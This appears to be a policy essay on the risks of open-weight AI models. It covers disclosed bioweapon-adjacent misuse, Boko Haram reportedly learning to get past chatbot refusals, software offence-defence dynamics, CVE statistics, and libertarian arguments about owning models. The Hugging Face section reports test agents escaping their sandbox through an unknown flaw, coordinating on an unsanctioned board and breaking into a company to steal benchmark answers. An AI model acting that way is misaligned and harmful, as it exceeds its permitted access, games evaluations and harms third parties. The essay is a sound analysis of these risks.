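When Anthropic published its five biological cases in September 2026, it knew of no other company that had disclosed possible weapons work on its own platform. In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher used two of the weakest models because filters blocked such work on the stronger ones, and Anthropic judged that the help they gave was mostly clerical. In another case, a reseller's customer had Opus 5 draft an entire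 grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The filter allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. The filter also did little to stop two researchers working on venoms and toxins, because Anthropic had designed it to keep novices away from known weapons rather than to stop professionals from studying new compounds.

Anthropic banned the accounts, though in the venom and toxin cases the only reason it gave was that they were used from a country where it does not offer service. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It does not consider the cases a sign that an attack assisted by Claude is imminent. The cases show that scientists with state links are willing to evade controls to use these models, but they provide little evidence about lone attackers.

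These cases also became known only because Claude is a hosted model. The shortage of known cases of biological misuse involving open-weight models is therefore poor evidence that such misuse does not happen.

The best evidence on terrorist misuse comes from a study of Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency in north-east Nigeria, which Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge published in July 2026. She held 57 interviews with 27 former members. Premium Times' *Boko Haram used ChatGPT, other AI tools to plan attacks, build bombs* reports their accounts of using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to plan attacks, improve surveillance, fix weapons and design explosives. Former commanders said foreign Islamic State fighters began teaching them around 2023 and supplied laptops and paid subscriptions. The trainers also taught them to get around the models' refusals. According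 to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, both of Boko Haram's factions set up dedicated AI units.

These are the recollections of people who left the group, and Premium Times found no platform records or forensic evidence in the 93-page study. The interviewees probably did not invent the whole practice, but Juelich acknowledges that she could not corroborate several claims or establish whether AI made Boko Haram more effective. Boko Haram is also much larger than the small groups this report considers, and it has foreign trainers. The accounts suggest that restricting models to hosted access does not by itself keep them from an organised group that can buy subscriptions and learn to get past refusals.

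The reported uses were all conventional. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* also reports that some former members were open to mass-casualty weapons, which is evidence of motive but not of ability. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", as extremists adopt commercial tools when they are useful. That fits what Juelich's interviewees describe. There is also no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*.

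### What held back Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo shows how far a private organisation could get without AI. It had thousands of followers, a great deal of money, its own buildings, and members with graduate training in biology and chemistry. In the early 1990s it repeatedly tried to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo, but caused no known casualties. Its anthrax was a strain used in animal vaccines, which does not cause the disease.

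Aum had more success with chemical weapons. It released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing about twenty people and injuring thousands. Its plant for mass-producing sarin never worked as intended. The group prepared the subway attack in a hurry because it expected a police raid, and it used an impure product and a crude means of release. Sarin does not spread from person to person, so the harm depended on how much the group could make and disperse. A contagious pathogen would not have that limit, so Aum's failures in biology matter more for catastrophic risk than its sarin attacks do.

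Aum was held back by a lack of published knowledge, but it also needed a dangerous strain, reliable production, an effective means of release and people who could recognise their own mistakes. AI can't supply a pathogen, although models that design genetic material or help to order it might make one easier to find where suppliers do not screen their customers. AI can describe how industrial equipment should work, but someone still has to build and run it. Better advice also would not have removed the pressure of the expected raid.

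Models seem most likely to help people recognise mistakes. They now outscore experts in written tests of troubleshooting, and a secretive group can't easily ask outside specialists why an experiment has failed. Such a group could consult a model without risking a tip-off, at least if no provider was monitoring the conversation. *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, similarly suggests that AI could improve bomb plotters' technical skill and make them harder to detect, either by advising them on secrecy or by reducing their need to contact other people.

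### Rare attacks, physical work and stronger models

Sceptics first note that people rarely attempt biological attacks, which may mean that few have the motive. David Manheim, who founded a non-profit concerned with humanity's long-term survival, told Transformer that "most people don't want to do terrorism".

Their other main argument concerns tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by practice and can't fully write down. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* describes biology as an apprenticeship trade in which even moving a small amount of liquid depends on feel, and students may need more than fifty attempts to get it right. Like Sandberg and Nelson, Olvera also treats an attack as a chain of steps. If an unskilled person has a 50% chance of completing each of seven steps, the chance of completing them all is less than 1%, and help with only some of the steps would leave the overall chance low.

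If a model raised the chance of success at three of the seven steps from 50% to 90%, the chance of completing the chain would rise from 0.8% to 4.6%. That is still low for any one person, but across a large number of attempts it would mean nearly six times as many successes. The calculation also allows only one try at each step. With three independent tries at every step, even the unaided person would finish 39% of the time. Real tries are not independent, since someone who misunderstands a technique will keep failing at it, and materials and time limit how many tries are possible. Good troubleshooting advice would also help people get past repeated failure.

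The laboratory trial only partly supports the argument from tacit knowledge. Cell culture depends heavily on feel and judgement, yet more than half of the novices with only the internet succeeded at it, which surprised Hong and colleagues. The novices found DNA assembly much harder, partly because the models gave them wrong answers. Sceptics may therefore overestimate how much tacit knowledge protects the public and underestimate how much the failings of mid-2025 models did.

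People who worry about AI and biology point to newer models and to laboratory services for hire. According to SFist's summary of New York Times reporting, anyone can now find scientific protocols online and buy synthetic DNA, and customers can hire laboratories to do parts of the work, with a chatbot helping to coordinate them. Hiring a laboratory replaces manual skill with money and the ability to give correct instructions, which models are good at helping people write. But any supplier might refuse the order or call the police, so this route gives up some of the secrecy that a private model offers.

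The evidence from 2025 favours the sceptics, since models helped novices a great deal with written tasks but at most moderately in the laboratory. The evidence from 2026 is less reassuring, but much of it consists of developers' judgements about their own models and experts' accounts of what chatbots told them. Repeating the laboratory trial with current models and many more novices, and letting some of them order routine work from commercial suppliers, would test the concerns about both newer models and hired laboratories.

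## Whether wide access helps attackers or defenders more

A model that finds flaws in software can help a criminal break into a company, or help the company fix them first. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer therefore needs to know how much it would help defenders as well as attackers. Supporters of open weights emphasise the benefit to defenders. In their July letter, quoted by CBS News, the companies argued that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect attacks and respond to them.

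The offence–defence balance is the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them. For AI, it depends on whether an equal gain in capability helps attackers or defenders more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people use the term for several outcomes, including how readily attacks occur and how much damage they do. These outcomes can move in opposite directions. For example, a technology might make small thefts more common but large disasters rarer. The argument for restricting access rests mainly on the risk of large disasters.

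### How the balance shifts as both sides invest

The simplest measure of the balance is a ratio of costs. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the ratio is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, object that this ratio can change when both sides spend more. A country that walls off half its border gains little, because an invader can go around the wall. Walling off the whole border costs twice as much but gives far more than twice the protection.

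Garfinkel and Dafoe find a similar pattern in software. Suppose a program has N flaws, an attacker finds A of them, and a defender finds and fixes D. If both search at random, the defender misses (N − D)/N of the flaws, so the attacker can expect to have A × (N − D)/N left to exploit. The second column of the table applies this formula to a program with 100 flaws, and the other two columns show what happens if the defender does not fix everything it finds.

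| Flaws each side finds | Exploitable if defenders fix all they find | If they fix half | If they fix one in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 | 46.9 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 | 79.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 87.5 |

When attackers and defenders each find only a few software flaws, they mostly find different ones, so extra effort gives the attacker more to use. Once each side finds more than half, the attacker increasingly finds flaws that the defender has already fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore thought that better automated tools would tend to help attackers at first, and would later tend to help defenders if they could find most flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. They also thought that defenders gain if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws. This supports wide access, since a defender who can run the attacker's model is more likely to find the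 flaws the attacker will find.

Defenders lose their later advantage if they fix half or fewer of the flaws they find, because more effort on both sides then never reduces the number of flaws that attackers can exploit. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises a related doubt, that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result matters in practice only if organisations invest in defence.

Defenders may also fail to catch up because they cannot cover every point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of a warship that fires missiles at incoming missiles. Each defensive missile has some chance of missing, and if the ship tried to fill the air around it with missiles, they would hit one another. If both sides double the number they fire, about twice as many attacking missiles get through.

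### When publishing knowledge helps defenders

In 2019 OpenAI delayed publishing the larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake text. Critics replied with an argument from computer security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find after giving the software's maker time to fix them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether that argument works for other kinds of knowledge.

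How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. It most helps people who are skilled enough to apply an idea but not to discover it. Publishing a model's weights extends that help to people who could not afford to train the model, which includes nearly all small actors. Publication helps defenders if it gives them new knowledge and leads more people to look for a solution. An effective solution also has to exist, and people have to adopt it.

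Software flaws meet these conditions well. Attackers can often find a flaw for themselves, the maker can usually write a fix within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in the master-key systems that many large buildings use, and the only complete remedy was to replace the systems by hand in each building. Some knowledge hardly helps defenders at all, such as a blueprint for a uranium-enrichment centrifuge, which does not help anyone build a better bunker.

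Shevlane and Dafoe expected much misuse of AI to exploit human habits, which are hard to change. Criminals had already used synthetic speech to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. People could stop trusting familiar voices, but that trust is useful. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research makes security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

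That conclusion predates models that can find software flaws by themselves. The flaws these models find are in software, so a patch may remove them. The critics' comparison with computer security therefore fits today's hacking models better than it fit GPT-2.

### What happened to software in 2026

The number of publicly recorded software flaws has more than doubled in a year. By 13 November 2026 the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next day, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws. Some of it has other causes. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) mentions that organisations have been adding old flaws to the records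 and that there is more software.

Attackers have exploited only a small share of these flaws, about 1.4% according to VulnCheck in November. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the number of recorded flaws rose by 45% in the first half of the year compared with the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited ones rose by 10%. The exploited share had been 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers were no more likely to exploit flaws found with AI than other flaws, and had exploited 14 of the 1,061 AI-found flaws that Garrity could identify.

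These figures support the view that openness favours defence, but a steady share of a growing total still means more exploited flaws. VulnCheck recorded 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. If it measured the share the same way in November, 1.4% of 100,222 would be about 1,400. Attackers also seem to be getting faster. The median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, although the number exploited within a month of publication stayed at about 200.

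Garrity concludes that, for now, giving defenders better models is more likely to strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. He also warns that flaws are often exploited months or years after they are published, so exploitation may still catch up. A count of exploited flaws also does not measure damage. One flaw in the control software of a power grid could do more harm than hundreds in website plug-ins, which accounted for much of the exploitation he recorded.

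The evidence also bears more on wide access to AI tools than on open weights. Anthropic has used its restricted Mythos models to search for flaws, but VulnCheck credits it with only 442 of the year's recorded flaws, about 0.5%. KIberblick attributes the rest of the AI-assisted discoveries to many separate researchers and companies. That supports letting many people search, but some of them may have used hosted models, whose providers could still watch for abuse.

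### Why finding flaws outruns fixing them

Anthropic's Project Glasswing uses Mythos to find flaws in widely used software, including many open-source projects. By 22 May it had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to Anthropic's figures, which the security site Openwall (2026) reproduced. On 2 November Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reports and 629 patches. The number of reported flaws with no known patch had roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

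VulnCheck counted fewer fixes than Anthropic did, using Anthropic's public ledger of findings. In an earlier count, it found 202 flaws marked as fixed and 2,096 that Anthropic had reported without confirming a fix. In its November review, covered by Infosecurity Magazine, it found 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, the people who look after each piece of software. On Anthropic's count, maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them, compared with about one in 23 on VulnCheck's November count.

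Fixing flaws is slower because people still do much of the work. Someone has to check that a reported flaw is real, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and publish it. Help Net Security calls human capacity the bottleneck and notes that a dip in published flaws often means people were on holiday or ill. Even checking has fallen behind. Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, confirming 94% of those reviewed. The company sent another 3,225 reports directly to maintainers and acknowledges that some may be false alarms.

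Organisations with plenty of engineers cope much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found with AI in one version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic reported in May that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times the usual number of patches. Many open-source projects have only a few volunteers, who don't gain time to fix flaws when outsiders help find them. A published patch also protects only the people who install it. The total number of flaws is fixed in Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, but people are adding new ones by using AI to write quick, disposable programs, whose flaws may never appear in any public record.

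The backlog overstates how many flaws attackers can readily exploit. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company found many duplicates among its reports and stopped counting them. The ledger also hides the details of flaws that Anthropic has not yet disclosed, so an attacker would have to find them independently. That becomes easier once a model of similar ability is available for download. Even if every patch issued by November had fixed a flaw reported by 22 May, 967 of those early reports would have gone unpatched for more than five months, leaving aside duplicates and withdrawn reports. That is longer than the roughly three months by which open-weight models trail closed ones in general ability. Giving defenders early access to a model therefore protects the public only to the extent that they can patch the flaws it finds before attackers get a comparable one.

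### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, and both sides of the dispute over open weights have drawn lessons from the case. OpenAI was testing two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. OpenAI (2026) says it had reduced the models' refusals and left off its usual filters to measure their full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the software they used to install programs. They then attacked Hugging Face because they inferred it might hold the answers to the test.

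No person directed the attack. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unsanctioned message board that week. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), the intrusion lasted about four days, and the agents obtained some of the answers to a different test.

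Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the break-in. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to use leading hosted models to analyse a record of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on their own machines, so the analysis did not send the stolen passwords and keys in the record outside the company. They finished in hours, when such an analysis would usually take days. Hugging Face had contained the attack before OpenAI made contact.

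Supporters of open weights see this as proof that defenders need models they control. The chip company Nvidia argued that defenders respond more slowly when they cannot run advanced AI on their own computers. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the victim had less capable tools than the attacker, whose operator had turned the restrictions off. The attack also happened even though the attacking models' weights had been withheld.

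Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own computers before an attack. It wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its staff could have used a hosted model for the analysis if a provider had approved them beforehand through a trusted-access programme, but they would still have had to send sensitive material to another company during an emergency. OpenAI added Hugging Face to such a programme after the attack.

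The case is good evidence that open-weight models can help defenders. It is weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models, because GLM-5.2 was already public and good enough for the investigation. It also shows little about small actors, since the attacking agents belonged to one of the world's leading AI developers and used its computing power. A criminal who downloaded a similarly capable model could remove its refusals too.

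### Why biology may favour attackers

In a July 2026 Anthropic post, Dario Amodei disputed the industry letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a sufficiently capable model could quickly turn a virus into a weapon that could start a pandemic, using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. Attackers could therefore finish first even if defenders received the same model on the same day. Amodei says rigorous testing before release should settle whether this concern is justified, and he does not call for a ban on open weights.

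His claim about attackers depends on models being more helpful in the laboratory than those of mid-2025, which gave novices at most moderate help. His claim about defenders is better supported. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days. British and American regulators authorised the first vaccines that December, and much of the world waited far longer for doses. Testing, manufacturing and distribution took nearly all of that time, so AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only a few days.

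Designing a countermeasure is sometimes the hard part of defence. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that decades of research had still not produced an HIV vaccine when they wrote. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests that even a very capable model of proteins might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study which suggests that offence already has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. Nobody has tested an engineered pandemic against modern defences, so these are reasons for concern rather than measurements.

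The main reply to Amodei is that defenders can prepare much of their response before an attack. Researchers can develop vaccines for whole families of viruses in advance, and governments can pay to keep factories ready to make them. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. That would be much faster than in 2020, but 100 days is still a long time in an uncontrolled outbreak.

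Early detection would reduce the harm done in those days. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage or patients' samples, and might find a new pathogen before doctors notice an unusual illness. If an outbreak starts with 100 infections and doubles every five days, it reaches about 26,000 infections after 40 days and about 410,000 after 60, so responding 20 days sooner would mean facing an outbreak one-sixteenth the size. The benefit depends on where laboratories are looking and whether anyone acts on the warning.

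Air filters remove airborne particles whatever virus they carry, so they can be running before an attack and work before anyone has identified the pathogen. Defences can also shrink an outbreak without preventing every infection. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, defences need to prevent just over two-thirds of those infections. Filters that prevented 40% and masks that prevented half of the remainder would together prevent 70%, so each infected person would infect 0.9 others on average. Biological defence has this advantage over software defence, because patching two-thirds of computers does not necessarily protect the rest. But filtration would do little against a pathogen that spreads mainly by touch or through food, and filters have to be installed in a great many buildings.

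These measures could make an attack much less destructive, which weakens Amodei's claim that defence must take years. They do not support the claim that publishing a powerful biology model would help defenders more than attackers. Governments can buy filters and monitor sewage without a public model, and vaccine developers could use the model through trusted access. Wide access would help some researchers whom a vetting system overlooks, particularly in poorer countries, but it would not speed up building factories or fitting filters.

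### What lets a defence scale

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work, but their reasoning suggests that growing investment eventually favours defenders if they can cover every point of attack and if covering a point reliably protects it. Software comes closest to meeting these conditions when its maker can send one patch to every user automatically. Wide access to models that find flaws will therefore probably favour defenders of browsers and major online services in the long run. The prospects are worse for programs that nobody maintains and for industrial equipment that operators rarely update, because more searching there mostly adds to the number of known flaws. Some of that equipment runs power and water supplies whose failure could be catastrophic.

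Vaccines generally protect against one pathogen or a group of related ones, while an attacker may have many to choose from. Air filtration is closer to a software patch because it protects against many pathogens at once, and the number of shared indoor spaces is large but finite. But every building needs its own equipment, and someone has to make it, install it and replace the filters. Protecting a country's buildings would therefore take years, while a developer can publish a model's weights in an afternoon.

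Delay also does more permanent harm in biology than in software. A company that patches a flaw too late can often restore its files from a backup, but a vaccine that arrives after a pandemic has spread cannot help people who have already died. The low share of software flaws that attackers exploited in 2026 is therefore little reassurance about pathogens, even if the same model can both find the flaws and help design a virus. Timing matters most in biology because defences already in place when a dangerous model becomes public can protect people, while those developed in response may come too late.

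## Property rights and activities that endanger others

Even if publishing a powerful model would help attackers more than defenders, some people think the state has no right to stop anyone from owning or running one. They regard a computer and the software on it as property, which owners may use as they like until they wrong somebody. The argument has three premises:

- People own their computers, the models they have lawfully obtained, and what they make with them.
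- Running a model harms nobody in itself.
- The state may use force only against people who violate other people's rights.

If these claims are all true, the state may punish someone who uses a model to attack a hospital, but it may not restrict in advance who has the model. Showing that a few users in a million are malicious does not answer the argument, because taking a model away from an innocent person would still violate that person's rights.

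### Locke and the ownership of AI

In *Locke, Meet Claude*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2026) bases his case for ownership on the ideas of John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher. Locke held that people own their labour, and that someone who mixes it with an unowned thing, for example by gathering wild apples, comes to own that too, at least if enough is left for others. Frazier applies this to AI that people tailor to their own values and work, such as an agent with access to their emails and files. He thinks that the more people tailor their AI, the stronger the reasons governments should need to interfere. He also expects AI to become part of how people earn a living, so restricting it could stop them from practising their occupation.

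Frazier accepts several limits. Locke objected to people taking more than they could use before it spoiled, and Frazier thinks this may count against companies that hoard training data or scarce computing power. Frazier also considers some AI regulation legitimate and grants that appeals to safety and national security "will sometimes be real". He objects to rules that come before the evidence or protect powerful companies from competition, and wants the government to bear the burden of proof.

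The appeal to labour works better for some models than for others. A lawyer who spends months fine-tuning a model on her own case notes has put a good deal of work into it, while someone who runs a downloaded model unchanged has put in almost none and has a claim to the copy only because the developer gave it away. But even an undisputed owner may not be free to use their property however they like. People own their cars, but the state decides who may drive on public roads. Locke himself held that nobody ought to harm another person's life, health, liberty or possessions. The dispute is therefore more about what the state may do when an owner endangers others than about who owns a model.

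### Right-to-compute laws

Montana was the first American state to write a version of this argument into law. The governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) bases a right to own and use "computational resources" on the state constitution's protection of property and free expression. The term covers hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning, so it is broad enough to include a model's weights. Any restriction on owning or using these resources for lawful purposes must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

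This wording resembles strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that American courts apply to laws limiting constitutional rights. The Act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. It gives four examples: risk management where AI controls critical infrastructure, action against fraud, protection from harmful deepfakes, and control of nuisances from data centres. None concerns weapons, but the list is explicitly incomplete. The test also applies to permits and mandatory testing, so a state licensing requirement for running a model would have to meet it.

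The Act binds only state and local government and does not affect federal law. A later Montana legislature could also repeal it or add exceptions, unless the courts agree that the state constitution already protects the right.

New Hampshire's House Bill 1124, *Relative to the right to compute* (New Hampshire General Court, 2026), used the same test and added privacy to the grounds for the right. A House committee endorsed it by 15 votes to none, and the House passed it in March 2026. The bill then went to the Senate and ended up in interim study. Citizens Count's *Protect right to own and use computing resources* (2026) records that it did not become law. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports that lawmakers in Ohio and South Dakota have considered similar bills.

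Preventing mass casualties would almost certainly count as a compelling interest under the test. In 2010 the US Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving foreign terrorist groups even training and expert advice, calling the fight against terrorism an objective of the highest order. A state would find it harder to show that a restriction was "demonstrably necessary". It would need evidence that the model substantially increases what a small actor can do, and that a milder measure, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would not be enough.

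The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models would have been a poor basis for a restriction because it showed no clear benefit to novices. Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon would be a better basis, especially if outside testers confirmed it. A state could then argue for restricting the weights of models that can give this much help.

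The test would still rule out many restrictions, including a ban on all open weights and a general limit on owning powerful processors, because both would affect thousands of harmless models. A state would also struggle to defend restricting a model when people could freely download an equally dangerous one, because the restriction would achieve little.

The effect of the test would depend largely on what courts accepted as a demonstration. A catastrophic attack would be the clearest proof that a model enables such attacks, but by then nobody could recall the weights. Courts could allow precautions if they accepted careful testing and expert judgement, but requiring evidence of actual attacks would rule out almost every measure meant to prevent the first one.

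**Code as speech.** Montana's appeal to free expression has a precedent in disputes over encryption in the 1990s. The US government treated strong encryption software as a military export, and people needed a licence to publish it online. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel held that his source code was speech and that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a new decision. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that the constitution protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that judges should consider what the code can do, and that national security can outweigh the right to publish it.

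These cases protect a researcher who publishes training code more than a developer who publishes weights. Programmers read source code to learn how something works, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Researchers do study weights, so a court might still find some expression in publishing them. Even then, the government could cite *Junger* to argue that it was regulating the model's abilities rather than anyone's ideas.

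### Why Nozick would neither forbid nor permit every risk

It is unclear whether someone who endangers others without hurting them violates their rights, and therefore whether a state that may coerce only rights violators may prevent such conduct. The American philosopher Robert Nozick took up this problem in "Prohibition, Compensation, and Risk", a chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The book defends a minimal state, which does little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud and enforce contracts. Nozick pictures a person's rights as a boundary around them. He asks why we should not forbid every crossing that the person has not agreed to, and why we should not instead permit every crossing as long as the victim is compensated.

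A ban on imposing risks without consent would rule out driving, because any trip might kill a pedestrian and a driver cannot get permission from everyone along the route. Mining and railways endanger bystanders too. Nozick discusses the legal scholar Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks, because everyone gains the same freedom in return. He finds this sensible but not entirely fair, since a child killed by a car never got to benefit from driving.

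A rule that permits every risk as long as victims are compensated fails because some harms cannot be compensated. Nozick counts people as fully compensated if they end up no worse off than they would have been without the harm. Nobody can compensate the dead in this sense, and hardly anyone could pay for thousands of serious injuries. Damages and insurance can cover many smaller harms, but not a pandemic that kills both the victims and the person who started it.

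Fear is a problem even when compensation is possible. Nozick imagines someone telling you that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does. The money might fully make up for a broken arm, but you would still spend the month afraid. If the law allowed this, many people who were never attacked would live in fear, and nobody would compensate them. Nozick thinks this justifies forbidding assault. He contrasts it with being told that someone may take your car and will pay for all the inconvenience, which would not frighten you.

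Nozick also recognises that many acts can be dangerous together even when each is too safe to worry anyone. The many-users calculation is an example. He thinks people would have grounds to forbid the whole set, but that banning every act would be stricter than necessary. Somebody would have to choose which acts may continue, and he cannot find anyone in a society without a government who has the right to choose. A licensing authority could choose, but under his theory it has no clear right to do so.

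### Compensating people for a prohibition

Nozick's own solution begins with a driver who has epilepsy. Nobody can tell in advance whether he will ever hurt anyone. If other people make themselves safer by banning him from driving, he has to pay for taxis in a society where almost everyone drives. Nozick concludes that the people who gain safety must compensate him for this disadvantage. If the added safety is worth less to them than the compensation would cost, they should not impose the ban.

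People who prohibit a dangerous activity owe the person they stop compensation only for losses that leave him worse placed than people normally are. They owe nothing to a manufacturer who may not use an unusually dangerous process but has other profitable ones, or to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on them.

Applied to AI, this would mean a government could restrict dangerous models but would have to provide for people who needed them for ordinary purposes. A clinic that cannot send patient records to an outside company might receive a secure hosted service at public expense, much as the driver might receive taxi fares. A company would have no claim merely because it lost its most profitable product. A hosted service would not make up for the loss to people who want a private copy because they distrust providers and governments.

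In an example with invented figures, a restriction puts a million people at a disadvantage worth $200 a year each, or $200 million in total. If it lowers the annual chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in 10,000, it is worth $1 billion a year, and the public can afford to compensate the people it disadvantages. If it lowers the chance by only one in 100,000, it is worth $100 million a year and should not go ahead. But nobody can currently estimate the reduction in risk accurately enough to tell these cases apart.

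Nozick also limits what the state may prevent, which helps people who want to own powerful models. He distinguishes acts that could cause harm without any further decision from acts that lead to harm only if someone later decides to do wrong. A country may strike a neighbour that is about to attack, but not one that is growing stronger and might attack someday. He applies similar reasoning to publishing the plans of bank alarm systems, which is harmless if nobody decides to rob a bank.

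On this view, the state could not take a model from an honest owner just because the owner might turn malicious. A developer who publishes weights would resemble the person who publishes the alarm plans. But Nozick is less certain about this limit than about the rest, and says he does not know whether preventive restraints, in which he includes gun control, differ in justice from other precautions on which every legal system depends. Where restraint is permissible, he requires compensation for the disadvantages it causes.

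The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* finds a tension in Nozick's account of rights. A property rule lets owners refuse any interference, while a liability rule lets others interfere if they pay for the loss. Nozick's chapter on risk treats rights as if only liability rules protected them, but his later argument against taking the fruits of people's labour relies on property rules. Anyone who uses his property rules to defend owning a private copy of a model therefore has to explain why liability rules do not apply to dangerous property.

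### The reply that only aggression justifies force

Libertarian anarchists, who think private agencies should replace the state, reject Nozick's compromise. The economist Murray Rothbard, the best known of them, argued in a 1982 essay on Mises Daily that people may use force only against someone who has begun an overt act of aggression. In his view, pointing a gun at someone qualifies, but frowning at them from across the street does not, however frightened they are, and neither does merely possessing a weapon. Mises Wire quotes his requirement that a threat be "palpable, immediate, and direct".

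Rothbard admits that waiting for an overt act can be dangerous, but he replies that acting early is dangerous too, because frightened people may attack someone innocent. He thinks the law can only move risk from one person to another and never reduce the total, since risk is subjective and nobody can add it up. This goes too far, because we can count deaths even though people may feel differently about danger. If the law stops someone from storing explosives beside a school, it burdens the owner, but fewer people will probably die.

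The philosopher Jared Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, defends a more careful version of Rothbard's position. He points out that Nozick permits force against procedures whose risks are unknown as well as those known to be dangerous, and he shares Rothbard's worry that this would let a government restrict almost anything. Warren sees a difference in kind between an armed robber trying to enter your home and a group of known robbers meeting for pizza. The meeting may make a robbery more likely, but it is not an aggressive act, and he thinks such an act, rather than some level of probability, justifies self-defence.

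Warren also doubts that there is a correct amount of compensation when the person has not agreed to a price. On Nozick's account, an offer can be fair even if the person knowingly refuses it. This is a problem for a plan to offer hosted access in place of private copies, because some people would reject the exchange at any price and the government would impose it anyway.

Warren concedes in a footnote that his alternative would not obviously cover drunk driving or "dangerous science experiments", which most people want the law to prevent. He also describes an exception that some natural-rights theorists accept for imminent catastrophe. His example is Professor Evil, who builds a machine that can destroy reality at the press of a button, and Warren would allow people to kill a mad scientist to save the world. The exception might cover someone assembling a biological weapon with a model's help,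 but it would not cover someone who only had the model, because no catastrophe would be imminent.

His argument also goes further than most opponents of AI regulation want. He concludes that people who believe in natural rights should doubt whether any state is justified. Someone who accepts police, courts and taxes has already rejected that conclusion and needs another reason to think that restrictions on AI go too far.

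### How much risk is too much?

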